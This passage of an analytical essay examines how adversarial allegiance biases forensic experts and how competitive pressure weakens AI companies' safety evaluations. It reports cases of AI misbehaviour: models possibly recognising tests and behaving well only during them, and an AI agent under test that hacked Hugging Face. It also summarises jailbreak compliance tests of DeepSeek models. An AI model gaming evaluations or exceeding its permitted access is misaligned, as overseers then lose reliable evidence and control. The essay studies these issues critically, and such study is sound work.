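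With a few changes, Lushenko's experiment could test at least the immediate effect of a rival. The scenarios would say that a rival, an ally or no other country had adopted the technology, and officers would estimate from test results how often it would fail. They would need test results because a scenario that states the precision leaves them little to judge. With about as many officers as before, each of these three conditions would appear in roughly 280 scenarios. If the estimates varied as much as in the drone experiment proposed earlier, that would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Having a public sample rate the same scenarios would show whether officers react less to a rival than civilians do.

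## Forensic experts who believe they were hired by one side

The cadets lost nothing by rejecting an algorithm's advice. An expert witness has more at stake, because the lawyer who chose her and is paying her wants a particular finding. *Adversarial allegiance* is experts' tendency to reach findings that favour the side that hired them. Psychologists have tested for it by randomly assigning trained experts to a side and asking them to assess the same evidence. Their main experiment is the strongest experimental evidence that taking a side in a contest changes how trained experts rate a risk.

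The experiment was about sex offenders. Twenty American states have laws that let a court confine an offender in a mental hospital after a prison sentence ends, if it finds that the person is likely to offend again. Psychologists and psychiatrists testify for each side. In real cases, experts for the state had given offenders much higher psychopathy scores than experts for the defence had, as Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) note in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*

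Those scores don't show that anyone's judgment changed. Suppose half of all psychologists are habitually severe, half are lenient, and none changes a score to please a client. If prosecutors hire the severe ones and defence lawyers hire the lenient ones, the two sides' scores will differ a lot. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a selection effect. In an allegiance effect, experts form opinions that favour the side that has already hired them.

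### The fake consultation

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to find out whether allegiance exists apart from selection. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered free training in two common risk instruments to professionals who agreed to come back and score case files for an out-of-state "justice system" at $100 a file. About three weeks after the training, participants met for 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence.

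*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post by a forensic psychologist, quotes from the script of the man who posed as a lawyer for each side. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were "a select group" more likely than other sex offenders to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender posed a high risk. In both roles, he hinted that more paid work might follow. Only four participants saw through the story, and the researchers discarded their data.

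Everyone received the same files from three real cases. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the files contained court and prison records, victim and witness statements, earlier psychological evaluations and an invented interview transcript. Some participants also scored a fourth offender, who was so low in psychopathy that defence experts had little room to give a lower score.

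The experts were assigned to sides at random, so severe and lenient scorers should have been about equally common in both groups. Lawyers did not choose the experts, so their choices could not explain a difference between the groups.

### About three points out of 40

One of the instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has a maximum score of 40 and relies heavily on the rater's judgment, for instance about whether a person is glib or superficially charming. In all three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence.

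Murrie and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. The largest was d = 0.85. Converting d into points requires the standard deviation, which we can estimate roughly from the range of scores. On one case, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34. With about 50 people in each group, those ranges suggest a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A three-point difference would then be

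d = 3/4.5 ≈ 0.67,

and d = 0.85 would be about 3.8 points. At d = 0.67, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference.

A three-point difference could matter in court, where an offender who scores 30 or more is usually considered dangerous. An offender whom neutral experts would score at 29 could fall above or below that threshold depending on who paid the expert.

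The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29 percent of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. That benchmark seems too low for these participants, who disagreed a lot even when they were on the same side. If the standard deviation was 4.5 points, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher in about 17 percent of pairs even without allegiance. The increase from 17 to 29 percent is still substantial, but much of the disagreement was unrelated to the client.

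Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed biased scoring. The two sides' scores overlapped widely, and a few extreme partisans did not account for the difference in averages. The researchers found no trait, such as experience, that distinguished the experts who were swayed. However, each expert worked for only one side, so the experiment could not show which individuals were biased. A prosecution expert who gave a low score might have given an even lower one for the defence.

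Experts may not recognize this bias in themselves either. In follow-up surveys, all participants agreed that adversarial allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. According to the investigators' project report in the grants database Grantome, public-sector clinicians considered private practitioners the most vulnerable, and older clinicians thought the same of younger ones.

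The lawyer's script makes it harder to tell how much of the difference was distortion. If a prosecutor's office brings only its most dangerous offenders to trial, a psychologist has some reason to expect high risk before she opens the file. But a PCL-R score is supposed to reflect the evidence in the file. If she raises the score because of what the prosecutor told her, and the court hears the same thing from the prosecutor, the court will count it twice. So the experts probably broke the scoring rules, but they may have done so partly because they believed the lawyer, not only to please him.

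### A more structured instrument

The Static-99R leaves less to judgment than the PCL-R. It adds up points for recorded facts, such as age and previous offences, to a maximum of 12. Prosecution experts again tended to give higher scores, but the difference was smaller and reached statistical significance in only one of the four cases. This suggests that structured scoring limits the effect of allegiance, although the two instruments differ in other ways. Experts still disagreed when using the Static-99R, and their scores for one case ranged from 2 to 10.

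Evaluators also have to interpret a structured score. To estimate risk from it, an evaluator chooses a comparison group of past offenders and reports how many of those with the same score offended again. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues of how 109 evaluators do this. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reoffending rates from routine samples, five-year rates, and confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the estimate is. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour rates from high-risk samples and ten-year rates.

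Any of these choices may be defensible, and more offenders will have reoffended after ten years than after five. But two evaluators who agree on the score can still give a court very different ideas of the danger. The survey can't show whether their clients caused this difference, because nobody assigned the evaluators to a side.

### How much selection adds

Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Sixty-eight percent would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Nine percent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. That nine percent averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, while those who would work for anyone averaged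 3.3. This self-selection could add to allegiance, though it involved only a minority of these psychologists.

The gaps between experts on different sides can be large when selection and allegiance can both operate. Health Imaging's *‘Alarming’ bias among doctors analyzing chest X-rays for black lung disease* reports on 63,780 X-rays from an American compensation programme for coal miners. Doctors working for the miners' employers found no black lung disease in 84 percent of the X-rays they read, compared with 63 percent for doctors working for the Department of Labor and 51 percent for doctors working for the miners. The three groups may have read X-rays of miners who differed in health, so the gaps may not be due to bias alone.

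The problem is worse in a study of asbestos lawsuits. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reports that doctors working for the plaintiffs' lawyers had found possible asbestos damage in 95.9 percent of 492 X-rays, while six independent doctors found abnormalities in only 4.5 percent. But the researchers had collected X-rays that the plaintiffs' doctors had already called positive, as AuntMinnie's *Part I* explains. Re-reading only positive results will make even an honest doctor look biased, because it reveals her false alarms but leaves out the cases where she correctly found nothing. Honest mistakes would explain some of the gap, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

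### Flawed evidence and ambiguous evidence

McAuliff and Arter (2016) tested whether experts favour their side most when the evidence is poor. They had 100 experts on how easily questioning can influence a witness's memory read a police interview with a five-year-old who had allegedly been abused. The researchers randomly varied whether the prosecution or the defence asked for the experts' help, and whether the interview was fairly sound or highly suggestive.

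The title of Palo Alto University's summary of this study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, is the reverse of the result. The experts' planned testimony favoured their own side only when the interview was fairly sound. When the interview was highly suggestive, even prosecution experts concentrated on its faults. Wishful thinking in the shock experiments was also weakest when the evidence was clear.

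The experts' side did not significantly affect how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview. It may therefore have changed what they planned to say in court more than what they believed. An expert asked to help the prosecution might list the points in its favor without having changed her mind about the case.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) found a similar pattern among 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Participants read an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer (p = 0.047). Who they worked for did not significantly affect how credible they rated the allegation (p = 0.060).

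Those two results differ less than they seem to. The side explained almost the same share of the remaining variation in both measures, 3.9 and 3.6 percent. On a scale from 0 to 100, credibility ratings averaged about 20 in the defence group, 27 in the victim's lawyer group and 28 in the court group, so the side may well have affected these ratings too. Participants had also read a letter arguing their side's position, and some may simply have found its arguments convincing.

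### Remedies that researchers have tested

Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method devised for intelligence analysts. They filled in a grid showing whether each piece of evidence fitted three explanations: that the account was true, that it was a deliberate lie, or that other people had suggested it. They were then supposed to favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The gap in credibility ratings between participants who believed the defence had hired them and those who believed the victim's lawyer had was about 8 points with the grid and 6 without it. The larger gap with the grid could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the grid helped.

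Simpler instructions have not worked much better. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, who told participants to consider evidence for and against a witness's reliability or gave them alternative scenarios. Neither approach reduced allegiance. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters from the two sides but could not produce allegiance, so the effect may depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

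Another possible remedy is to conceal from experts which side has hired them. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, tested this with 580 people, mostly scientists, who answered a probability question about an imaginary theft. Ten percent of the people in a building had used a stairwell. Recognition software correctly flagged 99 percent of them but wrongly flagged 11 percent of everyone else. It had flagged the defendant. Since the software correctly flagged 9.9 percent of the people in the building (0.1 × 0.99) and wrongly flagged another 9.9 percent (0.9 × 0.11), the probability that the defendant had used the stairwell was 50 percent.

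Participants who did not know their side were not clearly more accurate than those working for the prosecution or the defence. But this test could easily have missed a benefit of such blinding, because the researchers measured only how far each answer was from 50 percent, ignoring the direction. If working for the prosecution had raised someone's answer from 10 to 30 percent, the bias would have counted as an improvement, because the error would have fallen from 40 points to 20. Participants were also answering an online questionnaire, without a lawyer hinting at future work, so they may have felt little allegiance for blinding to remove.

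Telling participants that all 12 scientists on a panel had answered "50 percent" reduced the average error by about 3.5 points, a surprisingly small improvement for people who had just read the correct answer. This result has limited relevance to cases in which no answer is provably correct.

There is better evidence that irrelevant context can mislead examiners. Wong and colleagues describe British research in which fingerprint experts unknowingly re-examined prints they had previously judged to match. When someone suggested that the match was known to be false, most of their judgments changed to "no match". *Evaluating the validity of testimony* reports that handwriting experts are more likely to attribute a signature to a suspect if they hear that the suspect has confessed. A confession is relevant to guilt, but the examiner's job is to report what the handwriting shows, and the court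 can consider the confession separately. Withholding such facts until the examiner has reached a conclusion should prevent this kind of error, but an examiner who knows who the client is could still have an interest in pleasing them.

Some Australian courts have opposing experts discuss the case and testify together, which is called "hot tubbing". Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) simulated this with clinicians and doctoral students who judged whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. Prosecution experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defence experts did (d = 1.87), and testifying together did not reduce the difference. The researchers had assigned participants to the side they already favoured, so the difference reflects both allegiance and prior attitudes and is not comparable to the 0.85 that Murrie and colleagues found.

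Court appointment looked more promising. According to the project report for the same research, also on Grantome, prior sympathy for one side did not influence the ratings of court-appointed experts. Experts were randomly assigned to work for the court, so having a client with a stake in the result may be what causes an expert's attitude to bias the rating. However, only 93 people gave the first ratings and 48 completed the experiment, so each group was small.

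### From the courtroom to an AI company

A company's safety evaluator also has an employer with an interest in the result, and her evidence may be as ambiguous as a psychologist's case file. She can choose how to present an accurate failure rate, for example by comparing it with a worse system's. If 15 minutes with a lawyer and a hint of more work can change experts' scores, years of salary and friendships with colleagues might affect her judgment more.

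But the three-point gap is between two opposing sides, and Murrie and colleagues had no neutral group. If both sides' scores shifted equally far from those neutral experts would have given, each shifted by about 1.5 points, or d ≈ 0.33. This smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much a company's evaluator might differ from an independent one. Releasing a system that fails could also do a company serious harm, so it has a reason to want accurate findings, which a trial lawyer may not have.

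The experiment also varied only the client. None of the experts learned that an opponent was getting ahead, and none faced a threat from outside. The experiment therefore shows that having a side can bias a rating, but not that a threat makes the bias worse. An evaluator might favour her employer just as much if the company had no competitors. News of a rival could increase that bias by making her employer more eager for a good result. It could also leave her findings unchanged but make the company willing to release a system she has accurately described as unreliable.

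## Safety evaluations by AI companies in competition

People who test AI systems for the company that builds them usually have to think about a competitor as well as their employer, unlike the psychologists in the fake consultation. Their *safety evaluations* are tests or written assessments of whether an AI system is safe enough to train further, release or use. Pressure to beat competitors can weaken these evaluations in several ways, most of which don't distort anyone's judgment.

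Imagine a company that plans 90 days of tests on a new model and has promised to release it only if the chance of a serious hidden flaw is below 20 percent. Before testing, its evaluator puts that chance at 50 percent. If the flaw exists, each day of testing has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, so 90 days of tests would miss it about 16 percent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw falls to

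(0.5 × 0.16)/(0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5) ≈ 14 percent,

and the company can release it.

Now suppose the company hears that a competitor will release a similar model next month, and stops testing after 30 days. A test this short would miss the flaw about 55 percent of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 35 percent. An evaluator who reports 35 percent has judged correctly. If the company releases the model anyway, it has lowered its standard for release, since it used to require a chance below 20 percent. The evaluator's judgment is distorted only if she reports 14 percent, either because she treats the short test like the long one or because she explains away a worrying result. In either case, outsiders may see only that the company released the model two months early and announced that its testers had found no serious flaw.

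### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days, and linked the change to competition. The Decoder mentioned the shorter reviews soon afterwards in an article about OpenAI's new safety framework. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

That could be true. If automation tripled the daily chance of exposing the flaw in the example, from 2 to 6 percent, 30 days of tests would be about as good as 90. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody already thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of test quality, and it is no evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI read the results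 too generously.

A company can also test less by no longer testing for a particular risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework no longer required tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made considering these risks voluntary. When a company skips a test, there is no result to misjudge, but readers of its safety report may not notice the omission.

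Competition can also lead governments to shorten testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which the US government would test powerful new models 30 days before their release. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that an earlier version had set the period at 90 days. Trump cancelled that version hours before the signing ceremony, telling reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

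Trump's explanation concerned the disadvantages of delay, not the safety of the models, so he could have thought them just as dangerous as the drafters of the 90-day version did. Because the programme was new, worry about China reduced the testing officials had planned rather than testing already under way. Sheehan does not report why the final version specified 30 days.

Sheehan thinks the harm from delaying releases is exaggerated. Since 2023, China has required companies to test generative AI models extensively before releasing them. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and a model must answer at least 90 percent "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, yet China largely caught up with the United States over the same period. This is decent evidence that a country's AI industry can succeed despite mandatory testing, but weaker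 evidence that testing doesn't slow progress. China might have caught up faster without it, and Sheehan attributes the success mostly to researchers, capital and computing power.

### A lower bar for release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs which safeguards its most dangerous models need. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

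In this clause, the rival's release matters because an attacker whom OpenAI's model turns away can use the rival's model instead, so a failure of OpenAI's safeguards would do little extra harm. The release is not supposed to be evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe. In the threshold formula, it lowers L. With G = 1 and C = 0, lowering L from 3 to 2 lowers the acceptance threshold from 0.75 to about 0.67.

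That reasoning is sound for one company but can go wrong when several use it. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic attack in the coming year, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each company's contribution is small, but if ten of them relax their safeguards, the total reaches 15 percent. OpenAI could relax its safeguards only so far, because they must remain more protective than the rival's, but this lets the least careful developer set the limit. Fortune reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

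The conditions also require OpenAI to make a factual judgment. An employee who wants to match a competitor's release has a motive to conclude that relaxing a safeguard would not meaningfully increase the risk. Motivated reasoning can therefore still influence decisions under a policy that openly allows weaker safeguards. The promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly helps, because outsiders could then at least examine the argument.

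OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Other companies have used similar reasoning. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force that year allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

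Anthropic made further changes to its policy in version 3, adopted in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company can want flexibility for many reasons, but a commitment that binds only one competitor disadvantages it most when the others are close behind.

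### The charge that race arguments lower the bar

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify accepting more risk in military AI than engineers would accept in other critical systems. They also argue that the companies have decided how much risk is acceptable when that decision belongs to the public.

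They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr worked during an actual nuclear arms race but still proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in everyday life. This set an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, and Starr suggested a design target of 0.1. He also held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators, informed by public attitudes, should decide how much of it to accept.

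That division of labour would have helped the missile official. If testers had given her an estimate and somebody else had set the threshold, anyone could have seen which of the two changed after the news about the rival. But Starr's limits for power stations don't determine what the threshold should be for a weapon. A country can burn coal instead of building a reactor, but it may have no good substitute for a missile defence system, and even a fully democratic decision might accept a less reliable system for that reason. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that nobody has substantiated the supposed military advantage of adopting AI quickly. They add that unreliable systems could leave American forces more exposed to China, which would make haste self-defeating.

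Most of this concerns the standard that systems must meet and who sets it. Khlaaf and Myers West do not measure whether race arguments have changed anyone's estimate of how often a system fails. They do, however, accuse the AI industry of taking terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and giving them weaker meanings, which could affect such estimates. A defence official who knows the older meaning of "safety case" might think that a company has shown much more than it has. She would then overestimate the system's reliability, even if the company did not mean to mislead her and she had no wish to beat China.

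### Anthropic slows down

Race pressure does not always lead AI companies to lower their safety standards. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

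Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Amodei has also given Calvin a list of other choices that he considers good for safety and costly to Anthropic, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for state regulation when it was politically risky, and the delayed release of the Mythos model.

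These decisions show that companies in a race can resist some of the pressure, though it is harder to say how much they resisted. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A six-week delay is also easier for a company with one of the strongest models than for one struggling to catch up. Slowing down has commercial benefits too, since a serious accident could be ruinous, though Amodei is right that a critic could find an ulterior motive for almost any decision.

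The delay is evidence about Anthropic's risk threshold, not about how its evaluators interpret their results. A company can interpret its results too generously and still pause because its threshold is very cautious, and a company that interprets them honestly can still decide to take a large risk.

Anthropic's strategy also gives its evaluators an unusual motive. In the reply to Calvin, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company raises the industry's standards by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He argues that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. An evaluator who believes him has a reason beyond her salary to want a new model to pass. If she finds it too dangerous to release, Anthropic may fall behind, which she thinks could make the world less safe. She might therefore hope for a good result for unselfish reasons, and that hope could bias her assessment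 as easily as greed could.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

The best public evidence on how a company interprets its evaluation results comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. These reviews cover *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the possibility that AI could automate AI research and make progress dangerously fast.

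As part of a formal argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that Anthropic probably hasn't missed a serious problem that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the training processes it used, and its tests of the finished models. Each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

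Combining the four arguments takes judgment. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that a model is misaligned, and that each argument is three times as likely to look convincing if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the arguments are independent, the odds in the model's favour become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, and the chance of misalignment is about 1 percent. But a model that could recognise tests and behave well during them might undermine several arguments at once. If all four would fail for the same reason, together they are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance is 25 percent. An evaluator who wants a low estimate can therefore get one without misreporting any result, by treating the arguments as independent. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

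In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

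A method that would probably miss a higher risk is not worth much even when its conclusion is correct. Suppose a reader is 70 percent confident that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's method would conclude "low" 95 percent of the time if the risk is low and 80 percent of the time if it is higher. After reading that conclusion, her confidence should rise only to

(0.7 × 0.95)/(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 73 percent.

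She and Anthropic may both believe the risk is low, but nearly all of her confidence comes from what she thought before opening the report. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as the models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

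METR had criticised earlier assessments on similar grounds. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cautioned that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. The following May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so outside criticism seems to have had some effect.

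### Why the disagreement doesn't establish race pressure

The three critical reviews in about a year might have nothing to do with competitors, even if they look like a pattern of wishful thinking. Adversarial allegiance could make Anthropic's evaluators favour their employer even if it had no rivals. People who are optimistic about controlling AI may also be more likely to join Anthropic, while those who worry more go to METR, which would be a selection effect like the one among expert witnesses. Anthropic's employees also know more about how they trained the models, and may have good reasons for confidence but have explained them badly. Finally, "confidently ruling out" misalignment is a demanding standard that even a fair-minded evaluator could fail to meet.

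Anthropic and METR also disagreed mostly about the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. If the hope of staying ahead had pushed Anthropic's estimate far too low, METR should have arrived at a higher one. But METR's agreement is not strong evidence of accuracy if its reviewers share some of Anthropic's biases. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

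Some of Anthropic's conclusions went against its interests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards for eleven months, and raised its rating of that risk too. An evaluator intent on reassuring readers would probably not have disclosed this, but a biased evaluator can still report bad news and adjust her estimate less than the news warrants. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*, where he says the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions.

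A researcher could attribute the gap between a company and its outside reviewers to competition only if the gap widened when a rival came close and narrowed when the company was well ahead. The reviews so far can't show this because they cover different models and risks, and the reviewers had different access to evidence. Stronger models also tend to appear when competition is closest, so a widening gap might only mean that the newest models were harder to assess.

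### When a government tests a rival's models

Competition could bias an evaluator against a system as well as in favour of one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested both American and Chinese models. Sheehan describes its staff as technically skilled and says they have worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing for security risks. But CAISI could be biased against Chinese models, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win.

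In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The American reference models complied with 8 percent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI.

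Lutnick's enthusiasm is a reason to look closely at the tests, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Grader bias against DeepSeek for being Chinese is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If safety scores follow a bell curve, a rise in the failure rate from 8 to 94 percent requires scores to fall by about three standard deviations, roughly seven times the shift that the "own selection" label produced in the earlier hypothetical safety test.

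The choice of tests leaves more room for bias. Some jailbreaks work better on some models than on others, so an evaluator could pick one that a particular company had already learned to block. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It is reasonable for American users to want to know this, but a Chinese model is far more likely to fail such a test than an American one. An overall judgment of safety that gives this test a lot of weight will favour American models even if the testers are honest.

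An evaluation of a rival's model doesn't show that the home country's models are safe. An American official who reads that DeepSeek's model is much easier to misuse may feel better about the American one, although the American model's figure is still 8 percent. DeepSeek's result should affect which model she chooses, but it is little help in judging whether either is good enough for the job.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

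Companies can resist pressure to lower their safety standards by committing to a threshold before they know a model's results. *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. The model had passed a threshold that OpenAI calls "critical". Later that month, X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI would slow its development of models while it overhauled its research and training systems, because an agent it was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The slowdown responded to an accident, but in the earlier pause a preset threshold seems to have worked roughly as intended. However, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide release.

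AI companies can change the safety thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as taking effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The August risk report describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies have legitimate reasons to revise thresholds, since the field changes quickly and a bad threshold should be replaced. But a company could publish its results under both the old and new thresholds so that readers could see whether the revision changed the conclusion.

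Someone also has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then, strong models did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests no longer distinguished between them. When this happens, applying a fixed threshold takes as much judgment as an open-ended assessment, and a favourable reading of the evidence can keep a model classified as below the threshold even though nobody has changed the threshold.

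### Outside graders

Cotra argues that a catastrophe would harm independent scientists like everyone else, but they would not profit from speed as company employees do, so involving them should lead to different trade-offs between safety and speed. Cotra also thinks that companies' current claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. The most urgent job for outside evaluators would then be to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers don't have to rely on the judgment of either the evaluators or the companies.

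Competitive pressure can also weaken outside scrutiny of AI systems, even if every evaluator is unbiased. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. This might be a good reason for secrecy, since speeding up other developers could be dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that is the kind of evidence a second group of readers would most need to see.

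Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles Amodei wants Congress to write into law, along with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff, and thinks an accountant with similar social ties to Anthropic would be disqualified from auditing the company.

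A law could fix the problem of authority by letting a regulator choose the evaluator and guarantee access, but it would not automatically remove the social ties between evaluators and the company. Someone who spends every day with a company's engineers may come to share their hopes for the product, and closer access could make that worse. The small study of court-appointed experts gives some reason for optimism, since their sympathies did not influence their ratings when neither side was their client. But a government that appoints the evaluators may be anxious to beat China, in which case even evaluators who are independent of the company would not be independent of the race.

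### Estimates separate from decisions

Starr's distinction between measuring risk and accepting it suggests a simple reform. One team would estimate in writing the chance that a model causes a particular kind of harm, and another would decide whether the company can accept that chance. If the company later released the model because a competitor was about to release its own, the written estimate would not change, and the record would show that the company had changed its standard for acceptable risk.

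The estimate would have to be specific, such as a single number or a range of 1 to 3 percent over the next year. "Low" combines a probability with an opinion about how much probability is tolerable, so a company under pressure can keep the word and change what it means. Numbers are harder to reinterpret, but they can create false precision, and nobody has a settled method for calculating the chance that a model will escape human control. Even rough estimates would let outsiders check, after a few years, whether incidents a company had called improbable kept happening.

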